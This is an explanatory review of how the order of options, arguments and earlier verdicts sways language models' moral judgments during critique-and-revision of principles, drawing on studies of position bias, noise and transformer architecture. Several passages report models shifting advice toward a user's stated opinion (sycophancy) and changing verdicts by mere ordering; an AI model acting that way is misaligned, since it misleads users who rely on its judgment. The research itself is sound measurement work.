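# Order effects when language models critique and revise values or principles

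## What order effects are and how models revise principles

An order effect is a change in a judgment or text caused only by the order in which the same material appears. Survey researchers have studied order effects in people for decades, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show them too. Developers and researchers use these models to criticise and rewrite texts in light of written principles, and sometimes to rewrite the principles themselves, so an arbitrary ordering at one step could affect the final values.

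In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model whether a doctor should report a patient who still drives despite sudden blackouts and has told the doctor so in confidence. The user first gives a reason for silence, which is that patients who cannot count on secrecy stop telling doctors the truth. In the next message, the user gives a reason for reporting, which is that the man may kill someone on the road. The model advises the doctor to report. When the user sends the same two messages in the opposite order in a fresh conversation, the model advises silence. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of conversations like this in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. When the two considerations came in separate messages, the advice of all four models leaned toward whichever came last.

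Position bias is a tendency to favour whatever is in a particular place, such as the first or last option, regardless of content. It can produce an order effect, but an early argument may also change how a model interprets the next one, even if the model has no general preference for early or late text. A model's stance is the part of its judgment that stays the same when order and wording are balanced out. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) computes both stance and position bias from paired versions of a question. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours reporting the patient when that option comes first, and p₋ the probability when it comes last. The stance estimate is z = p₊ + p₋ − 1, and the position bias is b = p₊ − p₋. With probabilities of 80% and 60%, z is 0.4, a moderate preference for reporting, and b is 0.2. Counterbalancing means using several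 orders so that position bias cancels out or becomes visible. Swapping the order doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for the word "yes", so Huang also varies the wording and the answer labels.

A principle is a short written statement of how a model should behave or what it should value, for example "keep what patients say in confidence". A constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train, guide or judge a language model. In a critique-and-revision loop, a model repeatedly criticises a text and rewrites it in response; each pass is a round. Path dependence means that the final result depends on the steps taken to reach it, including their order. An order effect in one round need not create path dependence, since later rounds may undo it. Idealisation means trying to work out what a person, group or model would value with better information and after reflection,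 and some proposals would have AI do much of this work.

### Why rearranging a prompt can change the answer

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the pick as a weighted random draw controlled by a setting called temperature; at temperature zero, the program should take the most probable token. Because every token becomes input for the ones after it, a small early difference can grow within a single answer. For example, one order of the arguments might make "The doctor should stay silent" a slightly more probable opening, and if the answer opens that way, the rest of the advice builds on it.

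Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks with many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token draw information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens' content. Attention alone treats a prompt as an unordered collection of tokens, so it could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Transformers account for order in two ways.

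One is the causal mask. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, because a model in training would otherwise see the words it has to predict. In the doctor's case, if the argument for silence comes first, the model processes it without seeing the argument for reporting, then processes the argument for reporting with the argument for silence in view. Reversing the messages reverses this. The other is position encoding, a signal that marks where a token stands or how far apart two tokens are. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes position encoding, which represents order, from position bias, which results from how the architecture processes that order.

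Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out how the mask's effect changes as layers are added. For example, suppose each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, as *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) assumes for an untrained network. After one layer, the last token draws a third of its information from each of the three. After two layers, the shares are 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from the last, because information from the first token now also reaches the last through the second. Wu and colleagues proved that in a network with only attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as depth grows, regardless of the text.

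Working models do not collapse in this way, largely because they have residual connections, which carry each token's information past the attention step unchanged. If that bypass gets half the weight in the toy network, the shares after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%, so both ends outweigh the middle. Chowdhury derived this U shape in general and measured it in a 24-layer network before any training, with and without a common form of position encoding. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) let the weight of the bypass vary from layer to layer and showed that the total amount of mixing across layers determines whether the first token dominates. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average discrepancy between the calculated and measured influence of each token was 0.09 for their theory and 0.62 for the attention-only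 theory.

Position encodings that favour nearby tokens also increase the influence of recent text. For one such encoding, Wu and colleagues found that the most influential token is about t/(eᵐ − 1) positions before the current one, where t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the encoding's preference for nearby tokens. Adding layers therefore shifts influence toward the start of the text, while strengthening the preference shifts it toward the current token.

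Training data also contributes, though how much is less clear. In the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained, accuracy dropped for material in the middle only when the training data favoured both ends. Chowdhury's U shape appears without any training, but it describes how strongly each input token can affect the output, and Chowdhury does not claim that this predicts accuracy.

The theory explains why reordering a prompt can change a model's output, and why the beginning and end of the prompt are likely to have more influence. It does not predict which side of a moral question a given order will favour, so researchers need to measure the direction of the effect in each case. Huang found that the same model could lean toward the first option under one set of answer labels and toward the last under another. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of replications of political science studies,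 a model favoured the second-listed statement in one study and showed almost no overall lean in another.

### Noise, order effects and new information

A model might give different advice in two identical conversations, so getting different advice when the order changes is not enough to show an order effect. Some of this variation comes from random sampling, but some remains even at temperature zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites a finding by Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests from many users in batches, and that the make-up of a batch can change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes further variation to hardware and arithmetic precision.

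To separate an order effect from noise, a researcher can open many fresh conversations with the argument for silence first, and as many with the argument for reporting first, and count how often the model recommends reporting in each order. Verdicts will vary by chance even within one order, so only a difference between the two rates larger than chance would produce is evidence of an order effect. Suppose the model recommends reporting in 14 of 20 conversations under one order and in 8 of 20 under the other. The difference is 30 percentage points, but its standard error is 15 points, so the evidence is only suggestive. The same rates over 100 conversations per order would bring the standard error below 7 points and leave little doubt.

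Some researchers instead compare how often two calls disagree when the order is the same with how often they disagree when it changes. This test is less sensitive than it looks. If a model gives one of two possible answers at rate p in one order and rate q in the other, reordering adds exactly (p − q)² to the average disagreement within an order, so a shift of 10 percentage points adds only one point of disagreement. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, ran such a comparison on factual multiple-choice questions with three closed OpenAI models. Repeating the same prompt changed 1.7%, 6.2% and 16.8% of answers, while reordering the options changed 1.6%, 6.7% and 21.0%. They could distinguish the effect of reordering from that of repetition only for the last model, gpt-6-luna. For the other two, most of what looks like order sensitivity in a single comparison may be noise,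 although a modest order effect could still exist.

Order can also change results more than noise does. In *JEV versus LLMs*, 493 identical requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time, while swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% and 8.5% of pairs in two studies, so noise cannot account for most of those changes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found an even sharper contrast when models judged which of two answers was better. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself on repeated runs. Yet it favored the same position in about 69% of its verdicts when both orders were used equally often, so near-perfect agreement across runs does not rule out a position bias.

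Whether a study can separate order effects from noise depends on its design. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small models 50 comparisons per question and found that 13.6% of verdicts on average departed from the majority, but each comparison used a random order, so the figure combines noise with order effects. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, at temperature zero, so they have no direct estimate of noise. Their evidence for an order effect is that the verdicts they recorded moved mainly toward the later consideration, whereas noise would move verdicts toward the earlier one about as often.

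Noise and order effects are easy to confuse partly because both are largest when a model is close to a tie. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that run-to-run variation matters for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Huang describes a similar pattern for order and wording with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function σ that turns any number into a probability. The model endorses a course of action with probability σ((θ + m)/s) in one version of the question and σ((θ − m)/s) in the other, where θ is the model's stance, m is the push from the order or wording, and s is the width of the zone in which the verdict is uncertain. If m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the two versions give 62% and 38% at a tie (θ = 0), but 99% and 97% at θ = 0.8. The push is the same in both cases, so a model may look immune to order on easy dilemmas and still be susceptible on hard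 ones.

Many moral dilemmas are near-ties, so a noise estimate is especially important when testing models on them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 everyday conflicts from an online forum, running each conflict three times before changing anything. Repeated runs of the same model gave different verdicts in 4 to 13% of cases. Small irrelevant edits then changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is mostly within that range. Without the repeated runs, this would have looked like an effect of the edits.

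Order effects differ from reasonable responses to new information. Tennant and colleagues give the example of a promise to meet a friend for coffee, which one should normally keep, but which it is reasonable to break after learning on the way that one's child has had a medical emergency. To test whether models respond to relevant information, they added a relevant new constraint to some conversations and talk about the weather to others. The talk about the weather did not affect the models' judgments. On a scale from −1 (definitely do not act) to 1 (definitely act), relevant facts moved the average judgment by as much as 0.66 in everyday dilemmas, although Claude Opus 4.6 hardly responded to new reasons for acting in dilemmas about AI agents. The same models can thus respond to relevant reasons and also show order effects. A model that never changed its verdict would pass a test for order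 effects but fail this one.

A change in the model's answer counts as an order effect only when the order is arbitrary, and sometimes the order carries information. A user who mentions the danger on the road only after the model has advised silence may be signalling that they want a different answer. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for later messages in general. Similarly, if a constitution states that its principles are listed in order of priority, reordering them changes what it means.

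### Where order enters a revision procedure

Suppose a model drafts a policy on medical confidentiality and then revises it under a constitution with two principles, one about keeping confidences and one about preventing serious harm. When a critic chooses between two versions of the policy, one version has to come first. The arguments the critic reads for and against reporting a patient also come in some order, as do the principles themselves. If the model applies the principles one at a time, it applies the second to a text it has already revised under the first.

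Successive drafts also introduce an order, which is harder to counterbalance. A researcher can shuffle the options, arguments or principles within a round, but not the drafts, because each draft revises the one before it. To learn how order affected the final policy, the researcher has to rerun the whole loop from the start in a different order and compare the results.

The central question is whether repeated revision increases or reduces a small initial bias. Suppose listing confidentiality first makes the first draft slightly too favourable to silence. The bias may grow if the next critique starts from that draft and strengthens its reasons, but later revisions may gradually remove it if each round returns to the dilemma and the full set of principles. Much depends on carry-over, the share of a deviation in one round that survives into the next. No published study appears to have varied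 the order of presentation across many rounds of value revision. The available evidence comes from experiments on single judgments and short conversations, revision loops that researchers ran for other purposes, and mathematical models of repetition.

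## How the order of answer options changes a moral verdict

The smallest step in a revision procedure is a forced choice, where a critic model picks the better of two drafts or answers yes or no when asked whether a draft respects a principle. Even a yes/no question has an order, because the instruction "answer yes or no" lists one answer first.

Suppose a critic compares two drafts of a policy on medical confidentiality, one that lets doctors report dangerous patients and one that does not. It picks the reporting draft 70% of the time when that draft comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The stance z is 0.70 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.10, and the position bias b is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The critic leans slightly toward reporting, but position affects its choice more. Someone who tested only one order would conclude that the critic favours or opposes reporting, depending on which order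 they used.

### Separating the verdict from the word and the position

Swapping the two drafts reveals the bias in this example because only their places change. A yes/no question is harder to analyse because each answer combines a verdict, a word and a position. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve of reporting the patient? Answer only with yes or no" endorses reporting, produces the word "yes" and picks the first option. Asking whether it opposes reporting can show that its answers are inconsistent, but not why. A model that answers "no" to both questions may be drawn to the word "no" or to the option listed last.

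Huang separated these influences by testing every combination of them. In the basic design, each question has four versions, worded with "approve" or "oppose" and listing "yes" or "no" first. If a model treats approving and opposing as opposites, its rates of "yes" to the two questions add up to 1. Let d be their sum minus 1, so d is zero for a consistent model and negative for one that answers "no" too often. Huang measured d once with "yes" first (d₁) and once with "no" first (d₂). The effect of the word is the average, (d₁ + d₂)/2, because the position effect changes sign when the order changes and cancels out. The effect of the position is half the difference, (d₁ − d₂)/2.

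A model that tends to answer "yes" could be favoring either the word or the affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang ran further versions with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and also swapped which letter meant yes. The resulting eight combinations reveal what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative answer regardless of the question, the letter or the answer's position.

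The test used 20 moral dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing one person to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each, one action was expected to produce the better overall outcome and the other followed a moral rule. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the models could reason before answering. Huang collected 1.35 million answers, each in a fresh conversation, and based the main results on 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

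### How large the pulls are and which way they point

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off had the largest inconsistency, with d = −0.91 when "yes" came first. Its two rates of "yes" added up to 9% instead of 100%, so it answered "no" to almost everything. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this. A preference for the second option accounted for the other −0.21, meaning that "yes" was 21 percentage points less likely when it came first. Putting "no" first would still leave d at about −0.5, which removes less than half of the inconsistency. The exact figures are uncertain because about a fifth of its answers contained no usable yes or no.

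The direction of the position pull varies with both the model and the answer labels. The table gives Huang's estimates for seven configurations. A negative number means a pull toward the option listed last, and bold marks estimates whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Configuration | yes / no | A / B | 1 / 2 | + / − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | **−0.33** | **−0.15** | −0.07 | **−0.20** |
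| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | **−0.21** | **−0.08** | **−0.13** | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | **−0.13** | 0.01 | 0.00 | **0.13** |
| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking off | −0.04 | **−0.22** | **−0.23** | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | **−0.09** | **0.09** | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | **−0.05** | **−0.07** | **−0.08** | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, high reasoning | **0.05** | **−0.06** | 0.01 | 0.02 |

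Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward the last option with yes and no, toward the first with plus and minus signs, and toward neither with letters. Sonnet 5 showed almost no position bias with yes and no, but with letters or numbers it was over 20 points less likely to choose an answer that came first. A correction estimated in one format could therefore be useless or harmful in another. Huang did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons, so some of the smallest values in bold may be due to chance, but the larger ones are well beyond what chance would produce.

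GPT-5.6-Luna had a bias that changing the order of the options cannot reveal. Without reasoning, its yes/no inconsistency was −0.08 and its word pull was −0.03, both compatible with zero. With neutral labels, however, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of any configuration. It tended to choose the letter that meant "yes" whether the question was about approving or opposing. In a yes/no question, the word "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict, so a bias toward one and a bias against the other can cancel out.

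The +0.42 result depends on both the model and how the experimenter reverses the question. In a supplementary test, Huang replaced the whole question with one about the opposite action, instead of changing only "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and a pull of −0.29 toward the word "no" appeared.

Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning showed only small measured biases. Its yes/no inconsistency was −0.04 (−0.06 from the word and +0.02 from the position), and its verdict attachment with letters was −0.02. However, its answers switched from almost never to almost always endorsing an action within a very narrow range of stance, so few of the dilemmas could have exposed a bias. Huang treats its underlying susceptibility as unresolved.

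### What reasoning and free-text answers change

Models do not always reason when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls. When models did reason at length, the largest yes/no inconsistencies shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5.

Reasoning reduces some biases more than others. In Sonnet 4.6, the position pull fell from −0.13 to −0.02 with maximum reasoning, while the word pull stayed near −0.15. Some of that fall may not be due to reasoning, because Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others. In a separate comparison of the same model with thinking off, a related measure of order sensitivity roughly halved over seven weeks, from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's name and the prompts stayed the same. In Luna, reasoning lowered verdict attachment from 0.42 to 0.22, but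 the position pull stayed small and, if anything, grew from −0.05 to −0.07.

Another approach is to remove the answer options. Huang asked models to state in their own words what they would do, then had two judge models from different companies classify each reply. Both judges found a clear decision in 22,471 of 23,035 replies (97.5%), and they agreed on its direction in all of them.

To check whether these decisions reflected a stable stance, Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, with varied wording and reversed scales. The free-text decisions correlated strongly with the ratings across dilemmas (a median correlation of 0.87), and so did the stance z from the balanced yes/no questions. Three different methods therefore produced much the same judgment. A critic could in principle avoid a printed list of answers by answering freely and leaving the classification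 to another model. However, the text of each dilemma stayed the same, so the experiment does not show whether free-text decisions depend on the order in which a story presents its facts and reasons.

### Three other studies that reversed the options

Effects were smaller when models judged simpler cases and could think briefly before answering. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models whether the narrator of a short account had acted wrongly or acceptably. In one account, the narrator pours water on someone's open wound to remove bacteria. Each model judged each account 21 times with the verdicts in one order and 12 times with them in the other. In 82.7% of model-account pairs, all 33 answers were the same, and the average pull toward the first option was only 2.1 percentage points.

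GPT-5-mini was an exception to the average when Huang and Zhang asked models to answer a second time. It leaned toward the first option by 15.8 points in free replies, but toward the last by 23.3 points in yes/no questions and 12.9 points in a choice between labelled verdicts. As with Sonnet 4.6, the direction depended on the answer format. Most of the other models showed little or no effect of this kind.

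Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested four OpenAI models on two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a person onto the tracks. Each prompt asked a "Should I" question and instructed the model to answer only with "Yes or No". Himmelreich sent each prompt 100 times with the options in that order and 100 times with "No or Yes".

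Reversing the answer options had little effect on responses to the trolley problem. In both orders, GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time and o3-mini always did. GPT-4o-mini's rate of "yes" fell from 100% to 88%, but this change disappeared when the prompt described the situation instead of naming it. GPT-4o's answers varied more by date than by order. Nine days earlier, it had answered "yes" to an identical prompt 30% of the time.

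On the footbridge dilemma, the order of the options affected whether the reasoning models answered at all. With "No" listed first, o3's refusals fell from 55% to 28% of cases, and its "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%. For o3-mini, refusals fell from 86% to 52%, and "no" answers rose from 12% to 46%. The share of "yes" answers barely changed in either model, so counting only endorsements of pushing would have hidden the effect. In a revision loop, a similar shift could determine whether a critic raises an objection or declines to comment.

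The third study bears most directly on revising principles, because it tested which of two principles models treat as more important. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Five models read pairs of one-sentence stories, each about a violation of one principle, and chose the morally worse story. The stories came in six sets of differing severity, and the researchers presented all 21 possible pairs from each set in both orders.

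Wasson and colleagues tested whether the models' choices were transitive. If a model judges a breach of care worse than a breach of fairness, and a breach of fairness worse than a breach of loyalty, it should also judge a breach of care worse than a breach of loyalty. Otherwise, no ranking of the principles can describe its choices. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from each model's output, so random sampling could not have caused the differences between orders.

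Five models and six sets gave 30 comparisons of the two orders. Reversing the order of the stories in each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies where no ranking existed, in 26 of them. In 8 of the 30, it changed whether the choices formed a ranking at all. In one set, physical care dropped from first to second-last in the ranking by Grok, a model from xAI. Grok's two rankings differ on 18 of the 21 pairs in that set, so the order of the stories decided those answers.

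The average effect may be smaller than it looks from the figure of 26 out of 30. A ranking of seven principles depends on 21 pairwise choices, and a single reversal is enough to change it. If each choice independently had a 9% chance of reversing, about 86% of rankings would change. In *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping two political statements changed the winner at close to that 9% rate. So even modest order effects on single choices can make a list of priorities unstable, although Grok's near-total reversal must have come from something stronger.

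Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six sets, four of the five models produced nearly the same ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Counterbalancing can estimate a model's overall leaning, but it doesn't show that the model applies that ranking in any one conversation. The study tested only answers given without reasoning, and Huang's results suggest that reasoning could reduce the instability.

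### Which judgments are most exposed

Changing the order of the options is most likely to change a verdict when the model is nearly evenly split, as Huang's logistic curve implies. The results for individual dilemmas and the transitivity test both fit that pattern. In the transitivity test, GPT-5.2 was by far the most decisive of the five models. In half of its sets, it gave one side of every choice at least 90% probability. It also accounted for three of the four cases in which reversing the pairs left the result unchanged.

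In a stricter test, Huang used Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the original dilemmas to predict its biases on ten new ones before decoding any of its yes/no answers to them. The predicted average position pull was −0.37, close to the observed −0.32, but reusing the average from the original dilemmas, −0.33, would have been more accurate. The predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results (0.39). The model was nearly evenly split on all ten dilemmas, so the test could not show whether option order affects settled judgments less.

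A model shows an order effect only if it is both close to undecided and susceptible to the particular arrangement of the options. Sonnet 4.5 without thinking was near a tie on all 18 of Huang's main dilemmas, and GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17. Yet in yes/no questions, Sonnet 4.5 had a position pull of −0.21, while GPT-5.4-mini had one of less than 0.01.

A unanimous answer also doesn't show that a judgment is far from a tie, because a strong response bias can make an almost undecided model look certain. GPT-4o-mini endorsed pulling the lever in all 100 of Himmelreich's original trials. But when Himmelreich asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and defined "yes" as leaving it alone, the model still answered "yes" 91% of the time. If these two versions count as a pair, it endorsed pulling the lever with probabilities of 100% and 9%, which gives a stance of 0.09 and a response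 bias of 0.91. The negative question is awkward, and the model may have misread it, but the example shows why researchers should use balanced questions to judge how close a model is to a tie.

Order effects can also matter on items where a model consistently gives the same verdict, if there are many such items. Huang and Zhang studied the effect of user disagreement rather than option order. They found that a mildly worded opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when the model was near a tie than when it had always given the same verdict. But the consistent items produced about half of the total effect in the three most affected models, because they made up most of the set. If order effects follow a similar pattern, small shifts across thousands of easy choices could add up to a noticeable bias in a revision procedure.

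Revision may also create near-ties. A critic may first choose between very different policies, such as silence and reporting, but after several rounds it may be choosing between drafts that differ in a single clause. As the drafts become more alike, there is less reason to prefer either one, and their order is more likely to decide the choice. Each choice does little harm because the drafts are similar, but if the bias always favours the newer or the older draft, the effects could add up in the same direction.

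## How the order of arguments and earlier opinions changes a judgment

A critic that answers in its own words instead of choosing from a list still reads the arguments in some order. It may also see its own previous verdict or another model's before answering. Revision loops routinely create both situations, because each round presents reasons one after another and produces a judgment that the critic in the next round reads.

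### Two reasons in one message or two

Tennant and colleagues built their conversations from 200 short dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. Each dilemma has a scenario, a proposed action, one reason for it and one reason against it. In the one-message version, a simulated user gives the scenario and both reasons at once. In the two-message version, the user gives the scenario with one reason, the model replies, and the user then gives the other reason. Both versions end with the user asking what to do.

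The researchers ran each of the 200 dilemmas in both versions and both orders. They also varied the user's stated opinion (for, against or none) and what else the user brought up (five variants, including nothing, a relevant new fact and the weather). This produced 12,000 conversations for each of four models, or 48,000 in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the advice on a nine-point scale from −1 to 1. In a sample, its ratings exactly matched human ratings 86% of the time, while the human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

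Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 22.3%. Splitting the same reasons across two messages instead of giving them in one reversed it in 10 to 24% of cases.

The table shows the study's regression estimates converted to odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. In the first two columns, a ratio of 1.5 means the odds of more favourable advice are 1.5 times as high when the reason for acting comes last as when the reason against comes last. The third column gives the odds ratio for users who said early on that they should act, relative to users who said they should not. Bold marks effects with p < 0.001.

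| Model | Order, two messages | Order, one message | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | **1.66** | 1.02 | **1.85** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.55** | 1.10 | **1.77** |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **1.48** | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | **1.64** | 1.04 | **1.61** |

All four models favoured the reason they read last when the two reasons came in separate messages. When both came in one message, no model reliably favoured the first or the second, although order may still have shifted judgments on individual dilemmas in opposite directions.

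For GPT-5.4 Pro, swapping the order of two messages had about as much effect as reversing the user's stated opinion. The user's opinion had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which still favoured the later reason. This makes it less likely that Claude was treating the later reason as a hint about what the user wanted to hear. The comparison is imperfect because the user gave the opinion early, and later messages may have weakened its effect.

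Late objections had the most consistent effect. When the reason against acting came last, splitting the reasons over two messages made the advice less favourable in all four models. When the reason for acting came last, splitting them clearly increased support only in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Late objections accounted for almost all of the order effect in Claude. They may also be the more relevant case for critique-and-revision loops, which normally present objections after a draft.

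The two-message version separates the reasons and also has the model reply after hearing only one side, so the experiment can't show which change matters more.

Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, found a large difference between a single choice and a series of choices in another moral task. Eleven mostly older models chose between keeping money and spending it to spare another person painful electric shocks. They kept £0.36 on average in the single choice, but £7.28 overall in the series. Wording may explain part of the difference, because the single choice came with an open question about what the model would do, while each trial in the series came with a question about how much it would spend.

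### What one run per conversation can establish

Tennant and colleagues used one random seed per model because of cost, so the 13 to 22% includes some reversals that would have happened without any change in order.

The direction of the reversals still gives an estimate of the average order effect. Let r be the share of recommendations that move toward the later reason, and e the share that move toward the earlier one. Noise inflates the reversal rate, r + e, but on average it cancels out of r − e, which is the change in how often the model recommends the action when the order is swapped. Suppose 20% of recommendations reverse, 14% toward the later reason and 6% toward the earlier one, so the average order effect is 8 percentage points. The other 12 points could be noise, or they could include order effects in opposite directions that offset each other.

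The lean toward the later reason is well established. The order estimates for the two-message conversations are between 7.7 and 10.2 times their standard errors. Those standard errors are probably too small, because each dilemma appears in 15 variants and the regression does not let the order effect vary between dilemmas, but doubling them would still leave a clear effect in all four models. A single seed is therefore enough to establish the average direction of the effect, but not how many reversals order caused or which dilemmas it affected.

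In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave 20 model configurations opposing arguments in 15 legal cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58% of trials. As a rough measure of noise, they also recorded how often each model gave its most common verdict when it saw the facts without any arguments.

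A fair comparison must account for how often two identical runs disagree. If a model gives its most common verdict in a fraction c of runs, two runs disagree at most 2c(1 − c) of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget had c = 97%, so repetition alone would change no more than about 6% of verdicts, while reversing the arguments changed 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same budget had c = 92%, so repetition could change up to 15% of its verdicts, more than the 11% that changed with the order. Noise alone could therefore explain the Gemini result. It might also explain more of the Claude result than this calculation suggests, since strong arguments on both sides could leave a model less certain than the bare facts do.

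The legal experiment also shows that models do not always favour what comes last. Only seven of the 20 configurations had a statistically clear lean, five toward the second party and two toward the first. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict in 58% of trials but chose the first party 51% of the time. A coin toss would produce similar results, so a low overall position bias does not mean that a model is weighing the arguments well.

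Experiments on factual questions also found cases where earlier evidence had more influence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) moved one piece of evidence through a list of ten items, the rest of which were neutral filler. In four model configurations, the evidence changed the stated belief most when it came first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models stayed closer to their prior belief when supporting evidence came before opposing evidence. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models were generally less sensitive than other models to whether correct evidence came before or after conflicting evidence. A revision loop may therefore not always favour the latest argument.

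### How an intermediate judgment affects the final one

A critic often gives a verdict before it has seen everything. It might score a draft after reading the case for it, then again after reading the objections. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether the first score changes the second. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one block of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, in either order. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the conditions, the models also gave a rating after the first block.

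Each model judged 720 cases in separate conversations under the basic instructions, with about 180 for each combination of order and rating procedure. Repeating the judgments this many times makes it much easier to distinguish the effect of order from noise. The human results came from an earlier experiment in Poland with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training. The table shows the average final ratings.

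| Who judged | Intermediate rating | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| Humans | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| Humans | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Both models and the human participants gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, and giving an intermediate rating widened the gap between the two orders for all of them. The averages for the models are approximate because random assignment left the mix of cases slightly uneven. Both effects remained in each model when regressions adjusted for the case.

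Wasson and colleagues say it is unsettled whether order effects are larger in language models than in people. In this experiment, GPT-4o's order effect was similar to the human one with an intermediate rating and somewhat larger without one. The effect in GPT-5.2, the newer model, was smaller in both conditions, but two models from one company cannot establish that newer models are generally less sensitive to order.

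Giving an intermediate rating moved people's final guilt ratings further toward the latest evidence, lowering them when exonerating evidence came last and raising them when incriminating evidence came last. It raised GPT-4o's ratings in both orders, and GPT-5.2's mainly when the incriminating evidence came last.

Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may be anchoring on their earlier output, but simple anchoring does not fit all of the results. A model that has seen only exonerating evidence would presumably give a low first rating, and anchoring on it should make the final rating lower than it would be without a first rating. Instead, GPT-4o's final rating was 6.04 with a first rating and 4.77 without one. Perhaps the early rating makes the later evidence look like a correction, so the model moves further. Testing this would require a control condition in which the model answers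 an unrelated question between the two blocks, since any extra question could have the same effect.

The researchers also tried three changes to the instructions. One told the model to act as a legal expert, another told it to reason carefully, and the third told it to reason carefully and be ready to justify its rating. In GPT-4o, the instruction to reason carefully reduced the gap between the two orders by 0.32 points, about a fifth of its average size, and the other two had no reliable effect. In GPT-5.2, the instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased the gap by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it, and the other two made no clear difference. The order effect remained under every version of the instructions.

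Under these instructions, the models still had to answer with only a number, so they could not reason in writing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether explicit reasoning would help. The results do suggest that telling a critic to be careful or impartial is a weak safeguard, and that asking for justification could make the problem worse.

### When a model sees its own earlier verdict

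An intermediate verdict can also affect later answers by staying in the conversation. Huang and Zhang tested this by showing models an earlier answer and asking again, without any new argument or disagreement from the user. They compared the results with a model that drew a new answer at random from its usual distribution without seeing its previous answer.

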